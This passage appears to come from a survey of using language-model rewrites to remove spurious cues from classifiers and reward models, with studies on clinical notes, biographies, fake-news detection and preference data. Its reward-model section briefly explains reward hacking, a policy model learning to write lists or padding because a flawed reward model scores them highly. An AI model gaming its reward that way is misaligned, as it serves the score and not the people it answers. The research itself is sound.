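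which makes rare combinations count for more. Suppose that half of 1,000 notes describe a certain condition, and that one clinician wrote 95% of those and 5% of the rest, while a colleague wrote all the others. The 950 notes with common combinations each get a weight of 0.53, and the 50 with rare combinations get a weight of 10. Those 50 notes now count for as much as all the others together. By a standard formula for effective sample size, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, the 1,000 notes are worth only about 190 equally weighted ones.

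Rewriting keeps the content of all 1,000 notes and shows each in both styles. Feder and colleagues derive upper bounds on the error of reweighting and rewriting. The bound for reweighting grows as the link between cue and label gets stronger. The bound for rewriting does not, but it includes a term for how far the rewritten notes are from what the other clinician would have written, and more data cannot shrink that term. The theory therefore favours rewriting when the link is strong, the data are scarce and the rewrites are good.

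A simulation with numbers in place of text supports this. With 600 training examples and a strong link, edits that moved the cue only about a fifth of the way to its target gave better accuracy than reweighting. Reweighting did better once the training set was large enough. With roughly 2,000 examples, edits that moved the cue about 30% of the way reached 84.9% accuracy, compared with 93.4% for a classifier that saw only the relevant features. These edits never damaged the relevant content, so the simulation doesn't test the effect of errors like the one that removed the hypertension.

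Rewriting also depends on the rare notes more than the theory suggests. The prompting method has the language model imitate notes that the target clinician wrote about patients with the same diagnosis. In the example above, 25 notes would have to provide the style for 475 rewrites. If a clinician had never seen the condition, there would be no notes to imitate or reweight.

### Results at other hospitals and on restaurant reviews

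Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on MIMIC-III, a collection of over 2 million notes from critical care units at a Boston hospital, and tested them on notes from other institutions. One task was to find the medical conditions mentioned in a note. The embedding method raised precision (the share of reported conditions that were correct) by more than 7 points and recall (the share of actual conditions that the classifier found) by more than 8. Reweighting and three other training methods also helped, but less.

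These gains came from arithmetic on embeddings, so they support matching patients by their records but don't show that a language model can rewrite notes well. The evidence for prompting comes from 1,755 short restaurant reviews, which a simple word-count classifier labelled as favourable or unfavourable. The cue was whether a review mentioned food. In one version of the data, the cue had a correlation of 0.72 with the label during training, but this correlation did not hold in the test data.

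The auxiliary data were the diners' scores for food, service, noise and ambience. Some diners score the food without writing about it, so the score can determine whether the rewrite adds praise or a complaint. GPT-4 rewrote each review in the style of another review that had matching scores but a different value of the cue.

The table compares the approaches, with all scores in percent. The hospital columns give F1 scores for classifiers that look for private details left in notes after names and other identifiers are removed. The review columns give accuracy.

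| Training data | Private details, same hospital | Private details, elsewhere | Reviews, original data | Reviews, cue shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3 | 66.9 | 85 | 64 |
| Reweighted | 79.9 | 70.0 | 84 | 68 |
| With unmatched generated text | 80.4 | 66.5 | 80 | 62 |
| With matched text, cue not targeted | – | – | 84 | 70 |
| With matched examples, cue changed | 79.7 | 71.9 | 84 | 75 |

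Unmatched text gave the best score at the original hospital and the worst elsewhere, so a developer who tested only on local notes would have picked the wrong method. With the reviews, unmatched text lowered accuracy on both tests. GPT-4 had rewritten each review in the style of a randomly chosen one, which could easily turn a complaint into praise.

Changing the cue raised accuracy on the shifted reviews by 11 points, but matched rewrites that did not target the cue raised it by 6. The number of rewrites may partly explain the 5-point difference, since the full method added 2,537 and the untargeted version added 926.

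### What gender adds to a prediction

If cue and content are independent within each label, a cue shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount. Matton and colleagues' full formula adds that shift to what the content alone supports:

log-odds of the prediction = log-odds from the content + log( P(cue | label 1) / P(cue | label 0) ).

Suppose label 1 is "paralegal", label 0 is "attorney", and women make up 95% of the paralegals and 5% of the attorneys. If the content of a biography alone gives a 20% chance that the person is a paralegal, the odds are 0.25. For a woman, the model multiplies these odds by 95/5 = 19, which gives 4.75, or a probability of about 83%. For a man, it divides them by 19, and the probability falls to 1.3%.

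Changing the gender should therefore shift the log-odds by about 5.9 in every biography. If the shift varies widely, the independence assumption has probably failed. This could happen if, for example, the female attorneys practised family law more often than the male ones. A rewriter that changed only names and pronouns would then leave information about gender in the description of the work.

When Matton and colleagues reversed the 95-to-5 imbalance in the test data, the untreated models had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.271. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen paralegal a higher paralegal score than a randomly chosen attorney, so a value below 0.5 means the models usually gave the attorney the higher paralegal score.

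Much of this failure depends on the extreme imbalance, since the untreated models still reached 0.878 on reversed data with a 75-to-25 split. Without fine-tuning, the same models scored 0.814 when gender matched the 95-to-5 pattern and 0.762 when it was reversed, so they relied on gender far less than they did after training on the biased biographies.

### Editing at prediction time

Matton and colleagues' method edits biographies at prediction time. Claude Opus, a language model from Anthropic, produces a male and a female version of each biography by changing pronouns, titles and names, including names in e-mail addresses. The classifier scores both versions, and the method averages the results.

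In the example above, the average of 83% and 1.3% is 42%. A biography whose content gives an 80% chance would average 58%. Equal weights preserve the ranking, and in theory the AUROC, but the probabilities are poorly calibrated because they are too close to 50%.

Weighting each version by its gender's share of the biographies with this content fixes this. In the biased training data, women account for 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 23% of these biographies. Giving the female version a weight of 0.23 and the male version 0.77 yields exactly 20%, the probability that the content supports.

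Someone who has only the trained model cannot count biographies in this way. Matton and colleagues instead use the probability the model assigns to the text of each version. This requires a model that has learned to predict the biographies (all-token fine-tuning). A model trained to predict only the label (completion-only fine-tuning) gives unreliable weights. For such models, AUROC was 0.814 with the estimated weights and 0.945 with equal weights. Select-CTTA uses unlabelled texts to look for signs of bad weights and switches to equal weights if it finds any.

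The next table gives results with all-token fine-tuning. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies.

| Method | AUROC, link reversed | AUROC, no link | AUROC, same link as in training | Calibration error, link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.271 | 0.747 | 0.988 | 0.572 |
| Editing, equal weights | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.912 | 0.176 |
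| Editing, model's own weights | 0.930 | 0.924 | 0.921 | 0.051 |
| Training on balanced data | 0.938 | 0.949 | 0.958 | 0.067 |

Balanced training gives the best rankings of the three treatments, but it requires labelled data, access to the model's weights and enough computing power to retrain it. Matton and colleagues used a 96-gigabyte graphics processor for each run. The retrained model takes no more computing power to run than the original. Editing at prediction time requires no labels or retraining, but every new text requires calls to the editor and a separate prediction for each cue value. This means two predictions per text for two genders, but 50 for a hospital with 50 clinicians, and the editor would have to be able to imitate all of them.

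Balanced training also depended on the rewriter. The source data contained only 173 male paralegals for training, but a balanced set, including its validation examples, needed 550, so at least 377 must have been edited biographies of women. Matton and colleagues used equal numbers of edited biographies for the two occupations so that signs of editing would not predict the label.

Most of the reversed test set is edited too. It needed 276 male paralegals and 276 female attorneys, but the selected biographies included only 48 of each, so about 78% of the 582 test biographies had their gender changed. The paralegal biographies were also ones that the editor could turn into male, female and neutral versions. Ordinary biographies may be harder to edit, because some phrases, such as "chaired a women's bar association", reveal both gender and occupation.

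In a separate task, editing did worse than balanced training under one fine-tuning method, even though every edit was exact. Models graded solutions to mathematics problems, and the cue was a final sentence in which the user called the solution correct or incorrect, or was unsure. With completion-only fine-tuning, editing raised AUROC on the reversed test from 0.077 to 0.676, but balanced training reached 0.791. A model that could rely on the user's opinion during training may never have learned to check the mathematics well, and removing the opinion later does not teach it to. With all-token fine-tuning, balanced training had no such advantage (0.688 against 0.700 for editing).

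### When the cue carries real information

If the link between gender and occupation stays as it was in training, removing it from the training data lowers performance. AUROC falls from 0.988 to 0.958 with balanced training and to 0.912 with equal-weight editing. These drops are small compared with the loss when the link reverses, but someone who is confident that the link will hold has no reason to remove it for the sake of accuracy.

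Gender also helps predict occupation in the original biographies. Women make up 85% of the paralegals in the training pool and 38% of the attorneys. If the rest of a biography makes the two occupations equally likely, adding gender moves the probability of "paralegal" to 69% for a woman and 20% for a man. An employer might still refuse to judge individuals by their gender, however accurate the statistics, and that is a reason to remove the cue even when it makes predictions worse.

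When the future link is known and acceptable to use, a developer can take a middle course, using the decomposition to subtract the cue's term learned in training and add one calculated from the new population. For the original biographies, this would replace a factor of 19 for women with one of about 2.2.

Removing the influence of clinical style seems to reduce performance less. At the original hospital, Feder and colleagues' matched examples left the F1 score for private details almost unchanged, at 79.7 compared with 79.3 for the original data. A patient's sex differs from style because it affects the risk of many diseases at every hospital. Rewriting a note about a man with prostate cancer to describe a woman would also produce a note that could not occur.

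In social-bot detection, where a classifier decides whether a program or a person runs an account, even the relevance of the cues is in dispute. *Bot Meets Shortcut* (Zheng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) treats sentiment, emotion, topic and expressed values as shortcut cues. In one experiment, the researchers trained a RoBERTa-based detector on cheerful bots and negative humans, then tested it with the pairing reversed. On one data set, its accuracy was 5.1%, compared with 68.2% for a detector trained on balanced data. They then had a DeepSeek model rewrite posts with a different sentiment, and used the pairs of original and rewritten posts to retrain the part of the detector that represents text. This raised accuracy to 41.5%, still worse than guessing. That is a relative gain of 715%, and figures like this inflate the 59% average gain they report for text-based detectors. In another case, where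 the cue was expressed values, the same treatment lowered accuracy from 65.9% to 61.5%.

Zheng and colleagues argue that detectors should not use such cues, partly because bots and humans discuss similar topics in one of their data sets. But they cite earlier work that found differences in sentiment and topic between the two groups. If someone runs bots to spread a particular message, the topic is evidence that a text came from a bot.

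Rewriting can also make the labels wrong. Zheng and colleagues argue that the labels remain correct because the rewritten posts are highly similar to the originals and because earlier work found that language models can tell bots from humans. But when a language model rewrites a person's post, the detector learns to label partly machine-written text as human.

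## Narrow edits and traces of the rewriting model

A rewritten text can be poor training material even if its label and cue value are correct. The edits in a data set may all change the same few things, so that a model learns only those, or the rewriter's wording may reveal which texts it has edited. Both problems are forms of distribution shift. Researchers noticed the narrow range of edits first, in texts edited by people.

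### What a narrow edit hides

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether the inference pairs that workers had edited for Kaushik and colleagues were better training data than ordinary pairs. They trained RoBERTa on the 1,700 original pairs alone, on the originals plus their edited versions (8,300 pairs in total), or on 8,300 unedited SNLI pairs. On MNLI, which covers genres well beyond SNLI's photo captions, adding the edits to the originals improved performance, but no more than using 8,300 unedited pairs did. If editing a pair takes a worker as long as writing a new one, there is little reason to pay for edits instead of new pairs.

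Edited pairs share most of their wording. The set with edits contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the unedited set of the same size. Editing also seems to have made one cue stronger. Huang and colleagues tested the models on an existing challenge set in which every hypothesis ends with "and false is not true", which doesn't change the correct label. The model trained with edits did worse on this set than both of the others, including the one trained on only a fifth as many pairs.

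*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains how narrow edits can keep a classifier from learning useful cues. In its example, a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows, and an editor changes "eating" to "drinking" to make it a contradiction. In a simple word-weight classifier, the words shared by both versions cancel out, so "near" and "lady" can no longer act as cues. But "two" also cancels out, even though changing it to "three" would produce a contradiction too. The pair therefore gives the classifier no signal to check numbers, which it might have learned to do from ordinary data.

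Joshi and He make the argument exact with a linear model. The label is +1 or −1, and each feature equals the label times a fixed strength, plus random noise. The squared strengths of the meaningful features sum to 1, and so do those of the cue. A model fitted to unedited data uses both kinds of feature. Once the cue stops predicting the label, the mean squared difference between the outputs of this model and an ideal model that ignores the cue is 1/6, or about 0.17.

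Now suppose that the edits reverse only some of the meaningful features, with a share a of the total squared strength. The other meaningful features, like the cue, then go equally with both labels, so the fitted model ignores them too. Its error is

(1 − a) / ( 2(1 + a) ).

If the edits cover everything meaningful, a is 1 and the error is zero. If they cover a quarter, the error is 0.30, nearly twice that of the model trained without edits. Partial edits do more harm than good whenever a is below one half. (Joshi and He put the threshold at 0.767, apparently because their calculation treats the edited and unedited features as uncorrelated, although both depend on the label.)

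To see whether real edits behave this way, they sorted the edited SNLI pairs by kind of edit and trained RoBERTa on one kind at a time. Each training set had 700 original pairs and 700 edited ones, and the baseline used 1,400 unedited pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent on test pairs made by different kinds of edit.

| Training data | Inserted words | Replaced words | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
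| Unedited pairs | 74.9 | 75.2 | 69.3 |
| Insertions | 79.3 | 67.8 | 55.0 |
| Replaced words | 68.6 | 79.7 | 66.0 |
| Replaced phrases | 76.4 | 77.1 | 66.8 |

A model trained on insertions does better than the baseline on insertions but worse on the other two kinds of edit. Training on phrase replacements, a broader category, avoids most of this loss. Accuracy on MNLI rose as Joshi and He included more kinds of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 pairs. But the workers' edits did not become varied fast enough as the data grew, and beyond about 2,000 examples, unedited SNLI pairs were better training data for MNLI. The benefit also depended on the model. With the full edited set, BERT scored 60.2%, against 59.7% with unedited pairs, while RoBERTa scored 70.0%, against 73.8%.

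The same data explain the negation result. Most SNLI hypotheses with a negation were already contradictions, and the edits raised that share, presumably because inserting "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction. On MNLI pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation but does not contradict the premise, accuracy was 55.7% after training with the edits and 63.3% after training without them. The edits also raised the share of entailments among pairs with high word overlap.

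### Variety in recent models' rewrites

Joshi and He proposed having a generative model fill in blanks at different places in a sentence, which forces the edits to vary in location. DISCO does this phrase by phrase. Howard and colleagues instead allowed larger edits. In sentiment classification, these worked better than minimal edits on unfamiliar data, provided the new text stayed fairly close to the original.

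Without such constraints, recent models still tend to produce similar text. The strongest evidence comes from *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), which compared students' own revisions of 86 essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, with revisions by GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The models received the same expert feedback as the students. On a map of the essays' meanings, the students' revisions moved the essays a short way in many directions. All three models moved them further and in the same direction, into a region that no human essay occupied.

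When asked for minimal edits, the models changed the text less, but they still used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns, while the students' revisions typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. Some edits also reversed the meaning. One student had argued that America was not ready for self-driving cars because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. When asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the conclusion that America was not ready.

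Abdulhai and colleagues used small models and essays on one topic. Their study shows that recent models can rewrite narrowly, but they did not train classifiers on the results, so it does not show how much this would reduce a classifier's performance. Edits meant to change a label can be just as repetitive. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that models make similar changes in English, German and Spanish, although their edits in Swahili and Arabic differ more, so adding related languages may bring little new variety. *SALAD* (2025) defends simple prompts by arguing that the resulting edits offer enough different sentence patterns. For natural language inference, however, its edits only turn entailments into contradictions or the reverse, so they don't help a classifier learn the boundary with "neutral".

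The amount of variety lost depends on what one measures:

- Sentence structure becomes less varied. In *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025), the entropy of grammatical constructions was 3.34 for human news stories and between 3.22 and 3.28 for the models' versions.
- Vocabulary need not. In the same comparison, all but one of the models used a more varied set of word types than the human writers.
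- Wording becomes more predictable, and sentence lengths more even, when a Llama model rephrases a text, according to *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025).
- Whole collections become more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, cites an analysis of 880,000 texts by Sourati and colleagues, in which language models kept the core content but made the texts more uniform and less complex.

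Some of this similarity may come from how researchers measure it. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined a well-known claim that different models give much the same answers. The original comparison used answers to unrelated prompts as its baseline, which makes any two answers to the same prompt look alike. A smaller effect remained under a stricter baseline, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more diverse. This objection applies less to the comparison of student and model revisions, because both started from the same drafts and feedback. A plain instruction will therefore probably produce narrow rewrites, and better instructions may help.

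### How a trace becomes a cue

Uniform wording does more harm when it occurs with only one label. In the earlier example of 1,000 film reviews, half are positive, and negations appear in 100 positive and 300 negative reviews. Adding a negation to 200 positive reviews balances the cue and removes the 0.12 bits of information it gave about the label. But all 200 rewritten reviews are positive, while the other 800 comprise 300 positive and 500 negative reviews, with an entropy of 0.95 bits. For a learner that recognises the rewriter's wording, the average uncertainty about the label falls from 1 bit to 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.76. The rewriter's wording therefore gives 0.24 bits of information about the label, about twice as much as the negations did.

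The learner still gains 0.11 bits even if it detects only 80% of the rewrites and misclassifies 5% of the other reviews as rewrites.

Adding a negation to 100 positive reviews and deleting one from 100 negative reviews also balances the cue with 200 edits. Half the rewritten reviews are now positive, so the trace alone gives no information about the label. But every rewritten review with a negation is positive and every one without a negation is negative, so a learner that uses both the trace and the cue gains 0.24 bits of information about the label. The two kinds of edit may also read differently, for instance if the rewriter adds most of its negations with "cannot forget". The trace alone would then reveal the label again.

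Neutral paraphrases, which change the wording but keep the negation as it was, can fill the gaps. In this example it takes 300 of them:

- 150 positive reviews without a negation;
- 100 negative reviews with one;
- 50 negative reviews without one.

Half the reviews in every combination of label and negation are then machine-written.

| Plan | Texts rewritten | Information from the trace alone | From trace and negation together |
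|---|---|---|---|
| Add negations to 200 positive reviews | 200 | 0.24 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Change 100 reviews of each label | 200 | 0 | 0.24 bits |
| The same, plus 300 neutral paraphrases | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The drawback is that half the training data is now machine-written. The zeros also depend on the assumption that a neutral paraphrase carries the same trace as an edit that changes a negation.

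### Do classifiers learn the trace?

Fake-news detectors provide the clearest evidence that they do. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained detectors on real stories written by people and on fake stories, half of them written by people and half by ChatGPT. As with the 200 positive reviews, only one label had examples with machine wording. On celebrity news, RoBERTa-large caught 99.9% of the machine-written fakes and 78.0% of the human ones. When ChatGPT paraphrased real stories, the detector classified only 24.2% of the paraphrases as real, compared with 80.9% of real stories written by people. Two of the researchers had rated a sample of the paraphrases as about as authentic as the originals, so a trace that readers hardly notice can largely determine how a classifier labels a text.

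A follow-up, *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models* (Su, Cardie and Nakov, 2023), varied the mix of human-written and machine-written stories in the training data. When all the real stories in training came from ChatGPT and all the fake ones from people, the same model caught just 4.4% of machine-written fakes, because machine wording now indicated real news. Replacing a third of the human-written fakes with machine-written ones raised this to 98.0%. The direction of the error depended on which source was paired with which label in training, which is strong evidence that the detector had learned to use a story's source as a substitute for its truth.

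Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth over Tricks*, found the same weakness across 16 collections of true and false texts. They had Llama 3 8B rewrite texts of both kinds, then changed how rewriting was linked to the labels from training to test data. The average accuracy of a detector built on DeBERTa fell from 80.2% to 11.2%. A detector that simply could not tell true texts from false ones would score about 50%, so this one must have been following the rewriting pattern. Three detectors designed to resist bias also fell below 25%.

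When Wan and colleagues instead asked Llama to write as a younger or older person, accuracy fell only to 74.6%. Human judges could barely tell which age Llama was imitating, so texts with either label probably carried much the same trace of Llama's rewriting. Llama also often refused to rewrite false texts in these styles, and any refusals left in the data would reveal the label by themselves.

Search engines can develop a similar preference. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, found that retrieval models had no consistent preference for machine-written passages before supervised training, but a pronounced one after training on machine-written collections. Training on MS MARCO, a standard set of search queries and passages, also shifted rankings towards machine-written text. One explanation, from *Relevance Supervision Can Teach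 Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), is that passages marked as relevant differ from the others in features such as fluency, in much the same way that machine-written text differs from human text. A model can therefore respond to traces of machine writing even if no model has rewritten its training data.

Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, found no such effect in an experiment with multiple-choice questions. Each correct answer came from a real document, and a language model had written all the wrong ones. Five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words, distinguished correct answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.562). Xin trained one small model on these questions and another on a version in which every answer had been through the same kind of rewording. The model trained on the original questions showed no extra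 reliance on the trace. Putting an original wrong answer back into the reworded questions lowered its accuracy by 2.1 points, compared with 2.7 for the other model.

This is weak evidence that traces are harmless. Each model was trained once, for only 60 steps, and the first scored 28.3% on the original questions, where guessing gives 25%. The answer that Xin put back was also machine-written, so a learned preference for human text would not have led a model to choose it. At most, the experiment suggests that a faint trace does not become a cue immediately.

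### Mixing, paraphrasing and using several rewriters

Keeping a little human text in the training data is effective against general distribution shift. Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, gradually replaced human examples with machine-written ones in eight data sets for fact checking and question answering. Replacing up to 90% hardly lowered performance, but replacing the last 10% lowered it severely. Adding as few as 125 human examples to purely machine-written training data improved the resulting models.

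However, mixing original and rewritten texts does not remove a trace that predicts the label. In the first plan for the film reviews, 800 of the 1,000 texts are originals, yet the trace still carries 0.24 bits of information about the label. How well the trace predicts the label depends on the share of machine text under each label. A developer knows which texts the rewriter changed and can count them for every combination of label and cue before training, which is much easier than searching for an unknown cue.

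Paraphrasing examples of the underrepresented class corrects an imbalance directly. When Su, Zhuo and colleagues added ChatGPT's paraphrases of real stories to the training data, RoBERTa-large's accuracy on such paraphrases rose from 24.2% to 90.7%, and it caught 84.5% of human-written fake stories, up from 78.0%. Wan and colleagues combined paraphrases with factual summaries and versions in a neutral tone, and report that this made detectors more robust on all 16 collections.

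In the follow-up by Su, Cardie and Nakov, a detector trained on equal amounts of human and machine text under both labels was still most accurate on machine-written fakes and least accurate on real stories by people. Training only on human text made accuracy more even, and the detector still worked on machine-written stories. They recommend training on human text alone when nobody knows how much of the text the detector checks will be machine-written. Paraphrasing can also make a label wrong. Some wrong answers in Xin's data were computer code with one deliberate error, which a paraphraser might have fixed, so the instructions allowed the rewriter to change only names, comments and layout.

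Using several rewriters seems an obvious way to blur the trace, but two studies appear to disagree about how much a second model can hide. In both, a classifier tried to identify which model had written a text:

| Study | Original text | After paraphrasing | Classifier trained on paraphrases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* | 97.8% | 91.4% | Yes |
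| Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* | 98.7% | 53.1% | No |

The last column probably explains most of the difference. A classifier that Armstrong trained on examples of the rewriting methods identified the source of texts rewritten by those methods at least 99.3% of the time. A classifier trained on rewritten data likewise sees the trace together with the label throughout training, so passing the rewrites through a second model is unlikely to protect it. Models trained on generated text also reproduce its traces. After Sun, Yin and colleagues trained copies of one model on text from two different models, a classifier could tell the copies' outputs apart 98.9% of the time. Generated data can also pass on less visible traits.

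Using several rewriting models helps only if each one edits the same share of the texts under every label. If one model rewrites the positive reviews and another the negative ones, a classifier can infer the label from which model rewrote the text. Even when the work is divided evenly, traces common to all the models remain. Armstrong's detector separated machine text from human text almost perfectly after every kind of rewriting, though the comparison was easy because the machine texts were summaries and the human ones were paragraphs from company reports. In the study of news stories, pooling the output of all the models did not restore variety. The pooled text had a construction entropy of 3.27, lower than that of the most varied single model and the human figure of 3.34.

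Human editing removes part of the trace. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people revised machine-written drafts to match their own style, which made the drafts more varied. But one person's revised drafts still resembled other people's revised drafts more than that person's unaided writing. Another option is to leave the text unedited and use the record of which texts are rewrites. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) provides training methods that treat the source of each text as a known confounder, something that affects both the wording and the label. These methods are meant to keep predictions the same when only the source changes.

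### Testing on human text and machine text

A classifier can score higher on a test set made by the same rewriting model by learning the traces that model leaves, so the main test should use human text that no model has edited. Such a test shows whether rewriting has improved performance on ordinary writing, but it can't reveal a bias against machine text. For example, RoBERTa-large correctly classified four-fifths of the real stories written by humans but misclassified three-quarters of the paraphrased ones.

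That bias matters in practice because people increasingly write with language models. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an estimate that models generated 21% of the peer reviews at a major machine-learning conference in 2026. Evaluations of a classifier that will process such text need to report separate scores for human and machine text under each label, because an average can hide a group that the classifier nearly always gets wrong.

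## Preference data: teaching reward models to ignore length, flattery and jargon

Like a classifier, a reward model can pick up misleading cues, such as length, flattery or jargon, but the consequences are worse. A classifier's errors affect only the texts it receives, but developers use a reward model's scores to train another language model, which learns to write whatever scores well.

### From pairs of answers to a score

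A reward model reads a question Q and an answer A and returns a number, r(Q, A). The usual way to learn that number from preference pairs is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B as

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(Q, A) − r(Q, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Training minimises −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ) over all pairs, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

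Only the difference between the two scores matters, so a reward model can learn to favor any feature that is more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a widely used preference dataset. When only one answer was formatted as a list, people chose the list 65.5% of the time. A reward model that used only this feature would fit these pairs best by giving lists a bonus of log(0.655/0.345), or 0.64. For jargon the share was 54.4%, which corresponds to a bonus of 0.18.

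A bonus of 0.64 for lists seldom outweighs a large difference in quality. But a language model can turn almost any answer into a list far more easily than it can make the answer more accurate, so a model trained against this reward model will learn to write lists first, which researchers call reward hacking.

The harder one optimises against a reward model, the more its errors matter. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) had a language model write several answers to each harmful request and used an ordinary reward model to pick the best. Harmful requests succeeded 32.8% of the time when there were two answers to choose from and 42.1% of the time when there were 32.

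### Adding the cue to the rejected answer

Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five cues: length, list formatting ("structure"), jargon, agreement with the user's opinions (sycophancy) and vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. For each cue, they looked for Skywork pairs in which neither answer showed it. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected answer to add the cue, and the researchers paired this rewrite with the original chosen answer for training. They kept the chosen answer marked as preferred, reasoning that an answer rejected without the cue should also be rejected with it.

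Suppose a reward model gives the chosen answer 2 points, the rejected one 1 point and any list a bonus of 1.5. It ranks the original pair correctly and gives the wrong order a probability of 27%. When the rejected answer is rewritten as a list, its score rises to 2.5 and the probability of the wrong order rises to 62%. The training correction is proportional to this probability, so it is more than twice as large for the rewritten pair, and the obvious way to reduce the error is to lower the bonus for lists.

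The training sets were small, with 500 to 1,000 rewritten pairs per cue. For structure and jargon, Bharadwaj and colleagues used 750 rewritten pairs. To limit distribution shift, they added 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They added no ordinary examples for the other three cues.

To measure the effect, they needed to know what people think of each cue. They had GPT-4o produce 100 pairs of answers per cue that differed mainly in how much of the cue they contained, rewriting both versions so that the errors of rewriting would partly cancel. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Two measures compare these judgments with the choices of four reward models trained on Skywork:

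- the skew, which is how often a judge picks the answer with more of the cue;
- the disagreement, which is the share of pairs where the reward model and the human majority pick different answers.

Before the remedy, the reward models picked the longer answer 60.1% of the time, while people picked it 33.7% of the time. The models picked the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. They were almost indifferent to jargon, which most people disliked, so a reward model can misjudge a cue without favoring it.

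After training on the rewritten pairs, average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Cue | Change in skew | Change in disagreement | 95% interval for disagreement | Agreement among judges |
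|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 | 85.7% |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 | 77.3% |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 | 71.9% |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 | 74.1% |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 | 80.7% |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance. The skew gap halved while disagreement fell by only about a sixth, because two judges can favour a cue equally often but in different pairs. For example, if people and a reward model each pick the longer answer in 34% of pairs but choose independently, they disagree 45% of the time.

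The human verdicts are also noisy. The last column scores a pair as 1 if all three judges agreed and as two-thirds if only two did, so judges choosing at random would average 75%. The judges of length and sycophancy agreed no more often than that. Overall, they clearly favored shorter answers, but their verdicts on individual pairs carry little information, so no training could make a model agree closely with them.

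The judges agreed most on vagueness, but for that bias the judges were three of the paper's authors, because the questions concerned research on language processing. They knew the experiment's purpose and could easily recognise a vague answer, so the strongest result needs confirmation from outside judges. The training pairs and test pairs were also made with the same rewriting instructions, so a reward model could do better on the test by learning how GPT-4o carries out those instructions.

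Nobody checked that the rewritten answer was still the worse one. In the paper's example of padding, a short answer about the benefits of exercise becomes a longer one that recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day. Some readers would reasonably prefer the longer answer because that advice is useful. If the chosen answer was only slightly better to begin with, such a rewrite can make the preference label wrong.

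### Overcorrection

The reward models' disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection. Before training on the new pairs, the models had picked the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, but so had people, and the models had picked the sycophantic answer less often than people did. The new pairs could only lower these rates, which moved the models away from human judgment.

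This follows from the design, because the answer with the cue loses in every rewritten pair. A model can therefore still use the cue as a shortcut in those pairs, but to predict rejection instead of preference. In a set of 1,000 Skywork pairs where only one answer is a list, the list wins 655 and loses 345, so 310 more losses would make wins and losses equal. The structure run used 750 pairs in which the list lost, in a separate stage after the original training, so lists lost in at least three-quarters of the pairs the model saw during that stage.

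When the content was about the same, people preferred the structured answer roughly nine times in ten, presumably because lists are often easier to read, so equal numbers would also be the wrong target. The reward model should value a list as much as people do, and how much they value it depends on the question.

The two increases are well within the margin of error, so the evidence for overcorrection comes mainly from the design and the drop in skew. The published intervals are probably too wide, though, because they were calculated as if the scores before and after training came from different test pairs. Comparing the scores pair by pair would usually be more precise.

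Developers could reduce the problem by measuring human skew first and stopping when the reward model's skew matches it. They could also add pairs in which the answer with the cue is the better one. Bharadwaj and colleagues already had GPT-4o record whether each question called for a list, so for those questions a rewriter could turn the chosen answer into a list and leave the rejected one as prose. This would also put machine-written wording in chosen answers. At present GPT-4o's new wording appears only in rejected answers, so a reward model can use it to identify them.

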